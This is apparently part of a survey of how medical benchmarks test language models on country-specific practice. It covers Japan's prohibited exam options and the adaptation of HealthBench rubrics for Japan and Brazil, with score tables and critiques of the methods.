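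Seven Gemini models wrote a plan for each patient, with the region named in the prompt. One of the seven, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded the plans against the matching edition. The scores below are the average share of plans it rated acceptable. Bergamaschi and colleagues report the last row and the size of the changes, and the rest follows from those figures:

| What the model received | US cases | International cases | Gap in points |
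|---|---|---|---|
| Region named | About 69% | About 58% | 11.1 |
| Region named, with web search | About 69% | About 62% | 6.5 |
| Region named, with the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

All seven models did better on the US cases, but they may still have taken the region into account. The two scores in the first row add up to about 127%. If a model gave each patient the same plan in both editions, and no plan was acceptable under both, its scores could add up to at most 100%. So either the models correctly changed their plan for at least a quarter of the patients, or some plans were acceptable under both editions.

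Giving the models the matching edition of the guideline raised scores by about 19 points on the International cases and 13 on the US ones. The prompt named the region either way, so the gain must come from the guideline's text. The larger gain on the International cases suggests the models had learned less about the international rules than the American ones. But a model that had learned the British rule and still defaulted to the American one would also score higher when given the British rule. Testing the models without naming the region would have helped separate missing knowledge from habit.

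Some plans do look like the product of habit. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe models that used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but applied criteria more typical of the United States. The models had evidently identified where the patient was. However, they may have learned British doctors' vocabulary better than British thresholds, which would again be a gap in knowledge.

Text in the prompt seems to override the habit, whatever it is. With the matching edition of the guideline, the gap nearly closed for most of the standard Flash models, so much of the remaining gap came from the smaller Flash Lite versions. With the wrong edition, the models scored lower than they did with no guideline, on both US and International cases. A hospital in Leeds that gives its model a search tool could therefore get worse answers if the search returns American pages.

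The study has two main weaknesses. It used only Gemini models to write the cases, answer them and grade the answers. On a separate set of 200 cases, the grader's ratings matched doctors' ratings 89% of the time, but the researchers haven't yet validated its grading of the regional cases. A grader that favoured American practice might pass American plans on International cases and make the gap look too small. Grading criteria can also reflect foreign practice, as researchers found when they translated another test's criteria into Japanese.

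The other weakness matters more for the question of habit. The plans matched the International edition 11.1 points less often than the US one, but that gap doesn't show how many of the failed International plans matched the US edition. A plan to give the woman with diabetes the wrong blood test would count against the model just as much as a plan to start the statin. The researchers have American criteria for every pair, so they could also grade the International plans against those and count the US-default answers directly.

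### Questions that name no country

Exam questions rarely say which country they are about, because every candidate knows. A model has to infer the country, and sometimes it can do so from details in the question. One of the Korean questions in the prompt used by Kweon and colleagues is about a 13-month-old boy whose brother has measles. His record includes vaccines against tuberculosis and Japanese encephalitis, which American toddlers don't routinely receive.

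The language of the prompt is another clue to the patient's location. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that a model changed its advice on how urgently a patient needed care when the language changed. When told the patient's location, the model applied that place's norms, so it had learned them and was inferring the location from the language. The study had no doctors from each country for comparison, so it can't show which advice was right.

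If exam answers work the same way, models should give more answers that follow American practice when Polish questions are translated into English, unless the prompt mentions Poland. GPT-4o answered about 100 questions (4.1%) on Poland's licensing exam correctly in Polish but not in English. Those questions would be a good place to look for this effect.

It is debatable whether an American answer to a question with no stated country is a mistake. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people's requests for information, penalises answers that assume American law or institutions when the question gives no sign of a country. An answer still passes if it says prominently that the information is American or tells the user to check the local rules. A model that has to reply with a single letter can't do either, so it may lose a mark for an assumption that it would have disclosed in conversation.

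### Old rules and missing rules

Naming the country in every prompt removes this uncertainty. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) has 142 questions about Australian rules on subsidised drugs, billing, vaccination, urgent symptoms and doctors' legal duties. Epstein instructed the models to follow the Australian rules and not another country's practice. The 28 models scored between 51.5% and 92.7%. When Epstein supplied the text of the relevant rule, the models corrected 86% of the failures he analysed.

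Epstein also tried to trace the wrong answers that ten of the models gave in July 2026. He could classify 153 of the 571:

| Source of the wrong answer | Share of the 153 |
|---|---|
| An older Australian rule | 66% |
| Another country's rule | 22% |
| No rule that he could find anywhere | 12% |

About 34 of the wrong answers, or 6%, matched foreign rules, and Epstein doesn't say how many of those were American. Three times as many matched old Australian rules. The true foreign share could be much higher, since he couldn't classify the other 418 wrong answers. The share probably also depends on the subject. Billing makes up more than a third of the test, and a question about an Australian billing code has no American answer that a model could give instead.

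Some models did follow foreign rules on treatment. On a question about ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, 8 of the 28 models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. When given the Australian guideline, 27 answered correctly. All 28 models answered a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation incorrectly, but 25 of them gave the previous Australian rule. Supplying the guideline corrected both kinds of error, so a correction alone can't show whether a model had been following foreign practice or an old local rule.

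American guidance goes out of date too. In 2025, American heart specialists lowered the ten-year risk at which people with mildly raised blood pressure should start drugs, from 10% to 7.5%. Bergamaschi and colleagues include a case of a 57-year-old man whose risk is 8.4%. A model that recommends only a healthier lifestyle for him is following the old rule. On 630 cases based on recent changes to the US edition, the updated text raised scores by an average of 15 points, nearly as much as the 19 points the matching edition added on the International cases. Models that do poorly on British rules may do poorly on anything that appears rarely in their training data, including new American rules.

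Epstein's answer key was out of date on a question about how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after acute rheumatic fever that hasn't damaged the heart. The key gave ten years or until age 21, based on a 2017 article, but the Australian guideline had changed the minimum to five years in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer, and Epstein marked them wrong. When he sorted the July errors by source, he attributed six of these correct answers to another country's rule. He has since corrected the key, but most of the national exam sets contain far older questions than his.

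## Prohibited choices in the Japanese exam

Most medical exams treat all wrong answers alike. A candidate who chooses a pointless blood test loses the same mark as one who chooses a drug that would kill the patient. Spain's exam deducts marks for wrong answers, but the deduction doesn't depend on how dangerous the answer is.

Japan's medical licensing exam checks separately for dangerous answers by making some wrong options prohibited choices (*kinkishi*). A candidate who picks more than three fails regardless of total score. Researchers have counted how often language models pick them. Some of these options also seem to depend on Japanese law or practice, so the count might include answers that follow another country's rules.

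### The rule and the unofficial lists

The rule dates from 1997, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *医師国家試験改善検討部会 報告書* (2020), a review of the exam by an expert panel. It originally covered options that lead directly to a patient's death or the permanent loss of an organ's function. Kasai and colleagues give the example of removing the whole uterus of a patient who wants children when a workable alternative exists. An earlier panel added "extremely unethical" options in 2003. Neither definition mentions the law, although an illegal act could fall under either.

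The limit of three has stayed the same in recent years. It appears in the pass criteria for 2025 and in the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *第 116回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2022). In both, the limit applies to questions rather than individual options, so a candidate who picked two prohibited options in one question would apparently use up only one of the three.

An exam committee writes new questions every year and presumably decides which options to prohibit, though the 2020 review doesn't say so. The ministry publishes the questions and the right answers but not the prohibited options, and the 2020 panel left open whether it should publish those too. The rule was still in force in February 2026, when a new panel met to review the exam. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's minutes of that meeting, *令和７年度第１回 医道審議会 医師分科会 医師国家試験等改善検討部会 議事録* (2026), record a plan to discuss unpublished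 details of the exam in a closed working group and to finish a report around the end of the year.

Researchers therefore have to work from unofficial lists. Kasai and colleagues count 33 prohibited options in the 2018 exam, 40 in 2019 and 26 in each of the next three years. They probably took their list from the same exam preparation books as their figures on students' answers. Liu and colleagues say that only about ten questions per exam have such options.

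The two groups probably relied on different lists, or Liu and colleagues gave a loose estimate. For both figures to be right, ten questions would have to contain 40 prohibited options, which would mean that every wrong option was prohibited, and that is hard to believe. A model's count depends partly on somebody's guess about which options the examiners considered prohibited.

The types of prohibited choice may also have changed. The 2020 panel advised dropping the "extremely unethical" category because so few candidates picked these options that their usefulness was hard to judge. If the ministry took this advice, prohibited choices in newer exams cover only physical danger, and a count from 2025 isn't fully comparable with one from 2019.

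### How often the models of 2023 chose them

Kasai and colleagues tested three OpenAI models in March 2023. They also ran ChatGPT a second way, having it translate each question into English before answering. The numbers of prohibited options chosen were:

| Exam | Prohibited options | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, via English | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
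| 2020 | 26 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 26 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 26 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 151 | 23 | 13 | 8 | 2 |

GPT-3 exceeded the limit on prohibited choices in four of the five years and ChatGPT in one. The limit never changed whether a model passed, because GPT-3 and ChatGPT scored too few points to pass in any year, with or without translation, and GPT-4 passed every time.

Even random answers would include some prohibited options, so these counts need a baseline. Suppose each of the 151 options belongs to a different question with five options and one right answer. Someone guessing at random would pick about a fifth of them, or 30. That guesser would break the limit about four times in five on an exam with 26 prohibited options, and almost always on one with 40. GPT-3's total of 23 is only slightly better than guessing, since the guesser's total would typically vary by about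 five in either direction.

But GPT-3 wasn't guessing blindly. It got 37% of the questions outside the exam's required block right, and a model can't pick a prohibited option on a question it answers correctly. A fairer baseline assumes that the model's errors fall evenly on the four wrong options:

expected prohibited choices = number of prohibited options × (1 − accuracy) ÷ 4

For GPT-3 this gives 151 × 0.63 ÷ 4, or about 24. The same calculation for the others, using their published scores outside the required block, gives:

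| | Accuracy | Expected prohibited choices | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37% | 24 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | 51% | 19 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, via English | 55% | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 10 | 2 |
| Students' most popular answers | 93% | 3 | 0 |

GPT-3 chose prohibited options about as often as its other errors would predict, so it showed no sign of avoiding dangerous answers. GPT-4 chose far fewer than expected, and most of its wrong answers were not prohibited options.

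This is the best evidence in the study that the count measures something besides accuracy, but it isn't conclusive. Kasai and colleagues don't say how many of the prohibited options were in the required block, where the models did better. If all of them were, the number of prohibited options GPT-4 would be expected to choose would fall to about six, and choosing only two could more easily be luck. Prohibited options may also be less tempting than other wrong answers to anyone who knows some medicine. If so, a baseline that assumes errors are spread evenly across wrong answers is too high.

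The students' zero is less impressive than it looks because it comes from taking the most popular answer to each question. A prohibited option would count only if more students chose it than any other option. If one student in ten had picked each prohibited option, the average student would have picked about three per exam, right at the limit, and the most popular answers would still have included none. The real average is presumably much lower, since about nine in ten candidates pass. The preparation books give the percentages needed to calculate this average, which would be a better comparison for GPT-4 than the most popular answers.

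Translating the questions into English cut ChatGPT's prohibited choices over five exams from 13 to 8. Weak Japanese explains this better than the idea that ChatGPT was mostly following foreign standards of care, because translation leaves the medicine unchanged and removes a hint that the patient is in Japan. ChatGPT's accuracy also rose by about four points with translation, and Tanaka and colleagues found that translation raised GPT-3.5's score on the required questions of the 2022 exam from 53.7% to 60.4%. But the drop in prohibited choices could be chance, and ChatGPT made one more on the translated 2018 exam than on the original.

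### Newer models

OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4 in a small test that asked the models to recognise prohibited options. Yano, Ohashi and colleagues (2025), in *The Advanced Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Detecting Contraindicated Options*, used 15 text questions from the exams of 2019 to 2024, each with at least one prohibited option. The models first answered the questions and then had to identify the prohibited options. In Japanese, the results were:

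| | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Prohibited options identified | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Fifteen questions are too few to rank the models. A score of 11 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 90%, and 13 out of 15 with about 60% to 95%. Each model also answered only once, and no students took the test for comparison. Translating the questions into English made little difference to GPT-4, which got one more answer right and identified the same number of prohibited options.

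The most useful result is that o1 answered all 15 questions correctly, and so chose no prohibited options, but failed to identify two of those options when asked. A model can evidently avoid a dangerous treatment by choosing a better one, without identifying the danger. The exam only tests whether the model avoids the treatment, but a patient who asks a chatbot whether a particular drug is safe needs it to identify the danger.

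Liu and colleagues report that four leading models in 2025, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose no prohibited options on the 2019 and 2025 exams. On the 2019 exam, GPT-3 and ChatGPT had each chosen five, and GPT-4 had chosen one. The 2019 exam had been online for years and could have been in the newer models' training data, but the answers to the 2025 exam came out after all four models' training data ended.

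The four models chose no prohibited options, which is about what their accuracy would predict. Together they got 3.7% of their answers wrong. With ten prohibited options per exam, an even spread of errors would give less than one prohibited choice for all four models combined. With 40 prohibited options in 2019 and 26 in 2025, which is closer to the count by Kasai and colleagues, it would give two or three. The result is reassuring, but it can't show that the models are better at avoiding dangerous answers than other wrong ones.

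The same problem will affect any strong model. A model that gets 4% of questions wrong would be expected to make about 0.3 prohibited choices on an exam with 26 such options. Researchers would need dozens of exams to tell whether a model at that level tends to avoid prohibited choices, so the count stops distinguishing between strong models even sooner than the total score does.

### A dying man's request

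Kasai and colleagues print two questions on which ChatGPT chose a prohibited option. In one, a man dying of cancer at home begs his doctor to let him die that day. He developed back pain five days ago, and it has worsened despite medication. ChatGPT chose to help him die peacefully right away. The other options include telling him not to say such things, moving him to a hospice right away, and asking him why he feels this way, which is presumably the right answer.

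Kasai and colleagues explain that the option is prohibited because euthanasia is illegal in Japan. The option also fits the ministry's original definition of a prohibited choice, since it would lead directly to the patient's death. It would be a bad answer even in countries that permit assisted dying, because the man's pain may be treatable and nobody has yet asked him why he made the request.

The answer doesn't match American practice either. Some American states let terminally ill patients take a lethal drug themselves after a formal process, but no state lets a doctor administer it. ChatGPT's explanation is more direct evidence of what went wrong, because it incorrectly cited Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act as recognising euthanasia. The model referred to the right country's law but got its content wrong, which suggests missing or invented knowledge rather than reliance on American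 practice.

ChatGPT added that the doctor might also need to ask the man why he felt this way. In a conversation, it might have asked that question first, but the exam required it to choose one of five options, and it chose the worst one.

### Diabetes in pregnancy

The other question is about a 40-year-old woman who is 30 weeks into her first pregnancy. A clinic found sugar in her urine, and a glucose tolerance test gave readings of 90 mg/dL before the sugary drink, 190 after one hour and 160 after two. The last two are above the usual limits for gestational diabetes, which is diabetes that begins in pregnancy. The right answer is to divide her food into four to six smaller meals a day. ChatGPT chose oral glucose-lowering drugs if diet alone didn't work, which is a prohibited choice.

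Kasai and colleagues say that these drugs could cause malformations, low blood sugar, jaundice-related problems and too many red blood cells in the baby. Doctors in Japan generally use insulin when diet isn't enough. However, the option doesn't specify a drug, and the risks differ between drugs. Sulfonylureas, which make the body release more insulin, can lower the baby's blood sugar if they cross the placenta. Metformin works differently and rarely causes low blood sugar.

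Other countries treat metformin differently from Japan. British guidelines recommend offering it to women with gestational diabetes when diet and exercise haven't controlled their blood sugar. American guidelines generally prefer insulin because metformin crosses the placenta and there is less evidence about its long-term effects on children, but they allow metformin when a woman can't or won't use insulin.

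The prohibition therefore largely reflects a local standard. On a British exam, ChatGPT's option would reasonably describe the next step, and the question might have two defensible answers, because a patient can eat smaller meals now and take metformin later. The question has one right answer in Japan only because Japanese examiners rule out the drugs.

It is also a poor example of a US-default answer. An American examiner would probably mark the option wrong too, because it goes straight from diet to pills without mentioning insulin. It best fits British practice. ChatGPT may have drawn on British advice, or it may have applied the usual treatment for type 2 diabetes, where pills often follow diet, without accounting for the pregnancy.

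### Separating danger from local standards

The two cases suggest checking, for any prohibited option, whether a competent doctor in another country could choose it for the same patient. For the removal of the uterus and the dying man's request, none could, so a model that chooses either has made a dangerous error by any country's standards. But a competent doctor in at least one country could prescribe at least one of the prohibited drugs in pregnancy.

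Doctors could apply this check to all 151 options. Kasai and colleagues have released the models' answers, and the three models chose only 46 prohibited options in total, counting both versions of ChatGPT. A doctor who knows Japanese and American practice could read those in a day or two. We would learn little about Japanese medicine from GPT-3's 23 choices if most were dangerous everywhere. If many were acceptable in the United States, they would be some of the best evidence available that models apply American practice to another country's exam. The two published examples don't support that idea, but Kasai and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

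An option that is wrong only by local standards can still be dangerous. For example, some models in the consultations by Masuda and colleagues chose the Western dose of the stroke drug t-PA. Doctors elsewhere give that dose every day because they weigh its benefit against the risk of bleeding differently, but a Japanese hospital would have good reason to reject a model that recommended it.

### What the count adds to accuracy

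Accuracy can hide a dangerous pattern of errors. Two models could both score 90%, with one missing questions about obscure facts and the other choosing fatal treatments. Counting prohibited choices could in principle distinguish them, which is an advantage over MedQA, which penalizes all wrong answers equally.

Models choose too few prohibited options for the counts to compare them well. GPT-3 and ChatGPT each chose five in 2019 and three in 2021, although ChatGPT scored much higher on both exams. In 2022, GPT-3 chose three times as many as ChatGPT. Adding up the counts from several exams helps with weak models, but strong models now choose so few prohibited options that even their totals are small.

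The list also covers only a small share of the dangerous answers. The five exams had roughly 2,000 questions and therefore about 8,000 wrong options, of which 151, or about 2%, were prohibited. By contrast, the two clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT-5.2's errors on the Chinese exam rated more than half of them high-risk. The clinicians may have used a lower threshold than the Japanese examiners, and the exams differ, but the gap is so large that the Japanese list must omit many harmful errors. In the pregnancy question, for instance, another wrong option limits the woman to 1,200 calories a day, which could also harm her or the baby, but Kasai and colleagues don't label it as prohibited.

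The count treats all prohibited choices as equally serious. Agreeing to end a man's life counts once, and so does planning to give a pregnant woman a pill that British doctors prescribe, though the difference would matter a great deal to a hospital. Ratings like those of the Chinese clinicians cover every error and can reflect how serious each one is, but they depend on the raters' judgement and take far more time than comparing answer letters with a list.

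The rule was meant to identify candidates who are unfit to be doctors, but it isn't clear how well it does this even for people. The 2020 panel compared the number of prohibited options that doctors had chosen with whether the authorities later disciplined them. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to abolish the rule, which doesn't show that the rule works. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare also listed the rule's educational effect among the matters to consider, since students who know about the rule may study what not to do, but a language model gets no such benefit from sitting the exam.

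The forced choice makes the results even harder to apply to models. A student who picks a prohibited option has at least considered the listed alternatives, but a chatbot in use has no such list. It could suggest a dangerous treatment that no examiner thought of, or avoid a bad option by asking another question. Leading models chose no prohibited options on the exam in 2025, but some models still made critical mistakes in 2026 in Masuda and colleagues' consultations, where they had to propose treatments themselves.

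New data from the exam may become harder to get. The 2020 panel recommended that the ministry stop publishing the questions as a matter of principle, so that examiners could reuse good ones, and the 2026 panel is considering this again as part of a move to computer-based testing. Withholding the questions would keep them out of training data, but it would also leave researchers with only old exam papers and unofficial lists, unless the ministry agreed to run models on the exam and report which prohibited options they chose.

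## Free-text tests rebuilt for another country

On a multiple-choice exam, a model may recognize the Japanese dose of a drug among five options, or find it by ruling out the other four, even if it would never have suggested that dose itself. Kimi K2.6 easily passed Japan's 2026 exam but chose the Western dose of the stroke drug t-PA when it had to propose the treatment itself.

### How much the options help

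*From Small to Large* measured how removing the answer options affected models' accuracy on American-style and Indian questions. Twelve models answered 2,576 questions with the options and again without them, and another model judged whether the free-text answers matched the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Two models with extra medical training lost the most, 38 and 40 points.

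Some of the 31-point drop comes from questions that make little sense without their answer options. One Indian question asks for the true statement about a particular baby tooth. A model could write several true statements about that tooth and match none of the options, so the drop overstates how much models depend on recognising the answer.

Answer options can also mislead a model. *ClinEdge* (2026), a collection of hard cases with images, tested seven models on six cases in both free text and multiple choice. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed in only one format: ten times in free text and six times in multiple choice. Six cases are very few, but options could plausibly either help or hurt on a question that depends on local practice. Seeing the Japanese and American treatments side by side might help a model recall the local rule or lead it to choose the wrong country's treatment.

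Graders often mark free-text answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians, according to *MoveBench* (2026).

Criteria for good content carry positive points, and criteria for errors or dangerous advice carry negative ones. The score for a response is:

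score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available

A response that earns 14 of 20 available points but also meets a criterion worth −4 scores 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

### Translating a test and adapting it

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models, because they often use one country's tests in another. In *Adapting Tests in Linguistic and Cultural Situations*, Iliescu distinguishes adaptation from translation by the adapter's responsibility to show that the new version works as well as the original, not just that it reads well in the new language. Four of the 18 guidelines in the International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) are about confirming this.

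Most multilingual medical tests are translated but not adapted to medical practice in another country. HealMed's experts corrected the wording of its questions but did not change the medical content, and ClinicalBr has the same Brazilian cases in Portuguese and English.

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, first had GPT-4.1 translate HealthBench's conversations into Japanese and kept the English rubrics. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 in Japanese and 0.479 in English. They then used a Gemini model to check which parts of HealthBench would suit Japan. It classified 17% of the conversations and 61% of the rubrics as needing changes or unusable.

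The paper describes the 61% as a share of rubric criteria, but the counts add up to 5,000, the number of conversations. The Gemini model evidently labelled each rubric as a whole, so one unsuitable criterion among a dozen could have made it label the entire rubric unsuitable. No doctor checked the labels.

The paper's examples are also weaker than they look. In one, GPT-4.1 advised a person with diabetes to eat tofu and natto, and the grader failed the response for not mentioning foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. Failing it for that alone would be unfair, but the criterion also required advice to eat more protein in order to feel full. The response didn't give that advice, so it would probably have failed even if the rubric had listed Japanese foods. Another criterion concerned the unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid. Both Japan and the United States require a prescription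 for it, so the paper's objection isn't specific to Japan.

### How physicians adapted HealthBench for Japan

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, brought in physicians to do the adaptation. The result has 79 consultations with patients or other laypeople and 1,022 criteria. The work went through four stages:

1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and rubrics into Japanese. This machine translation also served as the version for comparison.
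2. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted changes, with citations. It replaced emergency numbers, drugs, guidelines and insurance arrangements that don't apply in Japan.
3. A specialist went through each case and chose the draft or the plain translation for each criterion, rewrote it or deleted it.
4. Two other physicians reviewed the result independently, and a group that included physicians settled the remaining disputes.

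Adapting a case for another country sometimes takes more than swapping names. In one case, originally in Italian, the user asks about a cough syrup. The Japanese syrup that replaced it has different ingredients, so if the adapters had changed only the product's name in the rubric, a correct statement about the Japanese syrup would have lost points. They had to rewrite the criterion to fit the Japanese product.

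The specialists accepted GPT-5.5's draft for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. The later reviewers had no objection to 93.6%. The drafts seem to have been good, but a specialist who starts from a finished draft may also overlook its problems. The reviewers still found five criteria that looked Japanese but contained foreign assumptions, such as the name of a Japanese institution attached to a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

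About a third of the final criteria (335) had clearly changed to suit Japan. Many of the others were only reworded. The researchers chose cases to cover different levels of expected change, so this share isn't an estimate for HealthBench as a whole.

### The same ranking with different marks

Eighteen models answered each consultation three times, and Hisada and colleagues marked the responses under the translated and adapted versions. Adaptation raised the average score only slightly, from 0.424 to 0.451. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

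τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Going by the published scores, 139 of the 153 pairs among the 18 models kept their order and 14 swapped, so Kendall's τ is (139 − 14) ÷ 153, or 0.817. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first and second. Qwen3-32B changed rank the most, falling from 9th to 14th.

The verdicts on single criteria were much less stable. In 44 of the consultations the adapters had changed the rubric but not the conversation, so the researchers could mark exactly the same responses under both versions:

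| Criteria | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Not changed, only marked a second time | 7.3% |
| Translated again, with the same content | 10.7% |
| All changed criteria | 17.7% |
| Rebuilt for Japan in GPT-5.5's draft | 25.5% |

The first row is needed because the grader, Qwen3.8-27B, doesn't always give the same verdict twice. A new translation alone raises the figure to 10.7%, so a little of the 17.7% must come from wording. The 25.5% is better evidence that the local content matters.

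Adaptation hardly affected the average score because gains and losses partly cancelled out. A response might gain nine points for giving a Japanese phone number and lose five for leaving out a Japanese screening rule. On the 44 consultations, the average rose by 0.018, which could be chance.

Marking free-text answers is also less certain than checking multiple-choice answers against a key. Two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the verdicts before discussing them. The grader agreed with the physicians' final verdicts more closely than the physicians had first agreed with each other, but the researchers checked this only on the adapted version. The choice of marker can also affect comparisons between languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two models answered 30 HealthBench cases in six languages, and both scored lowest in English. GPT-5.5 marked the English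 responses and human experts marked the rest, so the English scores may be lower because GPT-5.5 was stricter.

### Chest pain and the wrong phone number

One of the 44 consultations is about sudden chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive, and it mentioned #7119, a Japanese advice line for people unsure whether they need an ambulance. The response is sound advice in Japan, and it scored 0.84 under the adapted rubric and 0.51 under the translated one.

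The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese. The machine translation put the user's words into Japanese but left Brazil's emergency numbers in a rubric criterion worth nine points. The translated rubric also deducted points for not telling the user to take aspirin. Of the 25 criteria, 21 received the same verdict under both versions, so the difference comes from the other four.

None of the 54 responses from the 18 models met the translated criterion about the emergency call. When the criterion required the number 119 instead, 48 met it. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number.

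If a bad criterion lowers every model's score by the same nine points, the ranking doesn't change, and anyone who looks only at the ranking will conclude that the translation worked.

The same can happen with exams. If researchers translate a Spanish exam into Japanese and keep the Spanish answer key, a model loses a mark whenever it gives an answer that is right in Japan but not in Spain, and readers can't see this from the ranking. National exams written by local examiners avoid this problem unless their answer keys are out of date.

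HealthBench's conversations come from many countries. The foreign assumption in this example was Brazilian, and the cough syrup in the other was Italian. A model can therefore fail a translated test by giving the right local answer, or pass it by following the practice of the country the question came from. A translated test rewards US-default answers only when that country is the United States.

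### What the models got wrong about Japan

The adapted version also allows a comparison between the Japan-specific criteria and the rest. Most of the Japan-specific ones concern accuracy or completeness, so the models' scores on all the criteria of those two types are a reasonable yardstick:

| Model | Japan-specific criteria | All accuracy criteria | All completeness criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
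| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Average of 18 models | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.68. It lost points mostly because a rubric has about 13 criteria and few replies cover them all, and it had no particular weakness on Japanese matters. The score is compatible with the scores above 95% that leading models get on the Japanese exam, because no exam question requires a dozen separate points in one answer.

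Qwen3-8B, a small model, did much worse on the Japan-specific criteria. A version with further training on Japanese text gained 17 points on them, compared with 11 on accuracy and completeness. Better language skills alone should have helped about equally on all the criteria, so the extra gain suggests that the model also learned facts about Japan.

### Faults in the original rubrics

Some of the difference between the two versions comes from fixing problems in the original HealthBench rubrics rather than adapting them to Japan. Hisada and colleagues report that over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from those rubrics. In their appendix, the share is roughly a third of 67 flagged items. About 18 others came from GPT-5.5's drafts and only about five from the translation.

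Some of the original rubrics had obvious faults. In a conversation about postpartum depression, a response lost ten points for suggesting that the user skip or split doses without asking her psychiatrist, but gained seven for suggesting much the same thing. Another rubric gave ten points for "incorrectly" saying that a herbal mixture can't definitely cure migraines, although that is correct. A third deducted eight points for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. One criterion broke off mid-sentence.

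The machine-translated version kept all of these. Some verdicts therefore changed because of repairs that English-speaking users also needed, and a model's score on the adapted version isn't comparable with its score on the original HealthBench.

### Building a test from Brazilian guidelines

The other option is to start from local sources. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) builds two tests from 178 official guidelines that managers in Brazil's public health system must follow. HealthBench-BR has 1,780 statements written by GPT-5.2, half of them true. The false ones change a detail such as a dose or the interval between check-ups. Despite its name, it has no rubrics and takes nothing from HealthBench. PCDT-QA has 890 questions that models answer in free text, and GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a reference.

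The results below are for the half of the guidelines set aside for testing:

| Model | HealthBench-BR (true or false) | PCDT-QA (free text) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the guidelines | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with guideline passages supplied | 87.9% | 86.7% |

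Random guessing would score 50% on the true-or-false test. A model that could answer 59% of the questions and guessed the rest would score about 79%, so Gemini's 79.3% is less impressive than its 80.0% in free text. Free text isn't harder here, presumably because many of its questions are broad, while each false statement depends on one small detail. Gemini also labeled 63% of the statements true when only half were, so some of its errors may come from a bias toward answering "true".

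Supplying passages from the guidelines raised the untrained Qwen model's free-text score from 27.9% to 86.7%. This suggests that the model lacked the necessary knowledge, but the questions are based on those same guidelines, so the right passage often contained the answer. Training had a similar advantage because it used rewritten versions of all 178 guidelines, including those in the test half.

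In a side experiment, one version of the trained model learned a great deal about Brazilian guidelines and reached 86.3% on the free-text questions, but its score on a separate set of Brazilian residency exam questions fell from 67.8% to 63.3%. The training had damaged some of its other abilities, which may have hidden a small gain. Still, a large improvement in a model's knowledge of national guidelines can evidently fail to raise its score on an exam with few questions about them.

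### Adapting a foreign test or starting at home

Adapting a foreign test keeps its choice of topics. One HealthBench conversation is about a lung infection in a patient with cystic fibrosis, which is very rare in Japan. Physicians can correct every criterion in it, but few Japanese doctors will ever face the question, and subjects that matter mainly in Japan are still missing. In *医療系対話AIにおける評価基準の策定と自動評価手法の比較検証*, Ota, Saigusa and colleagues had physicians write a Japanese test from scratch because they considered translation inadequate. The team worked at Ubie, which also took part in JHealthBench-L.

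Local guidelines supply the right topics, but not the incomplete questions that worried patients ask. HealthBench-BR also can't identify answers that follow American practice, because its false statements are altered versions of Brazilian rules and some of its true ones presumably hold everywhere. Abonizio and colleagues don't describe any check of the statements by doctors.

| Method | Example | Source of the topics | Source of the marking standard | Main weakness |
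|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | HealthBench in machine-translated Japanese | Foreign test | Foreign test | Can mark good local answers wrong |
| Adapt | JHealthBench-L | Foreign test | Local physicians | Misses subjects that matter mainly in the new country |
| Build from local guidelines | HealthBench-BR and PCDT-QA | Local guidelines | Local guidelines | Doesn't show whether an error follows foreign practice |
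| Pair two sets of guidelines | Bergamaschi and colleagues | Points on which the guidelines differ | Both sets | Covers only those differences |

Adapting a test is affordable on a small scale. The physicians' work on 80 Japanese cases was budgeted at about 80 hours and cost around 860,000 yen, or about 11,000 yen per case. At that rate, adapting all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would cost about 55 million yen, and someone would have to revise the criteria whenever the guidelines changed.

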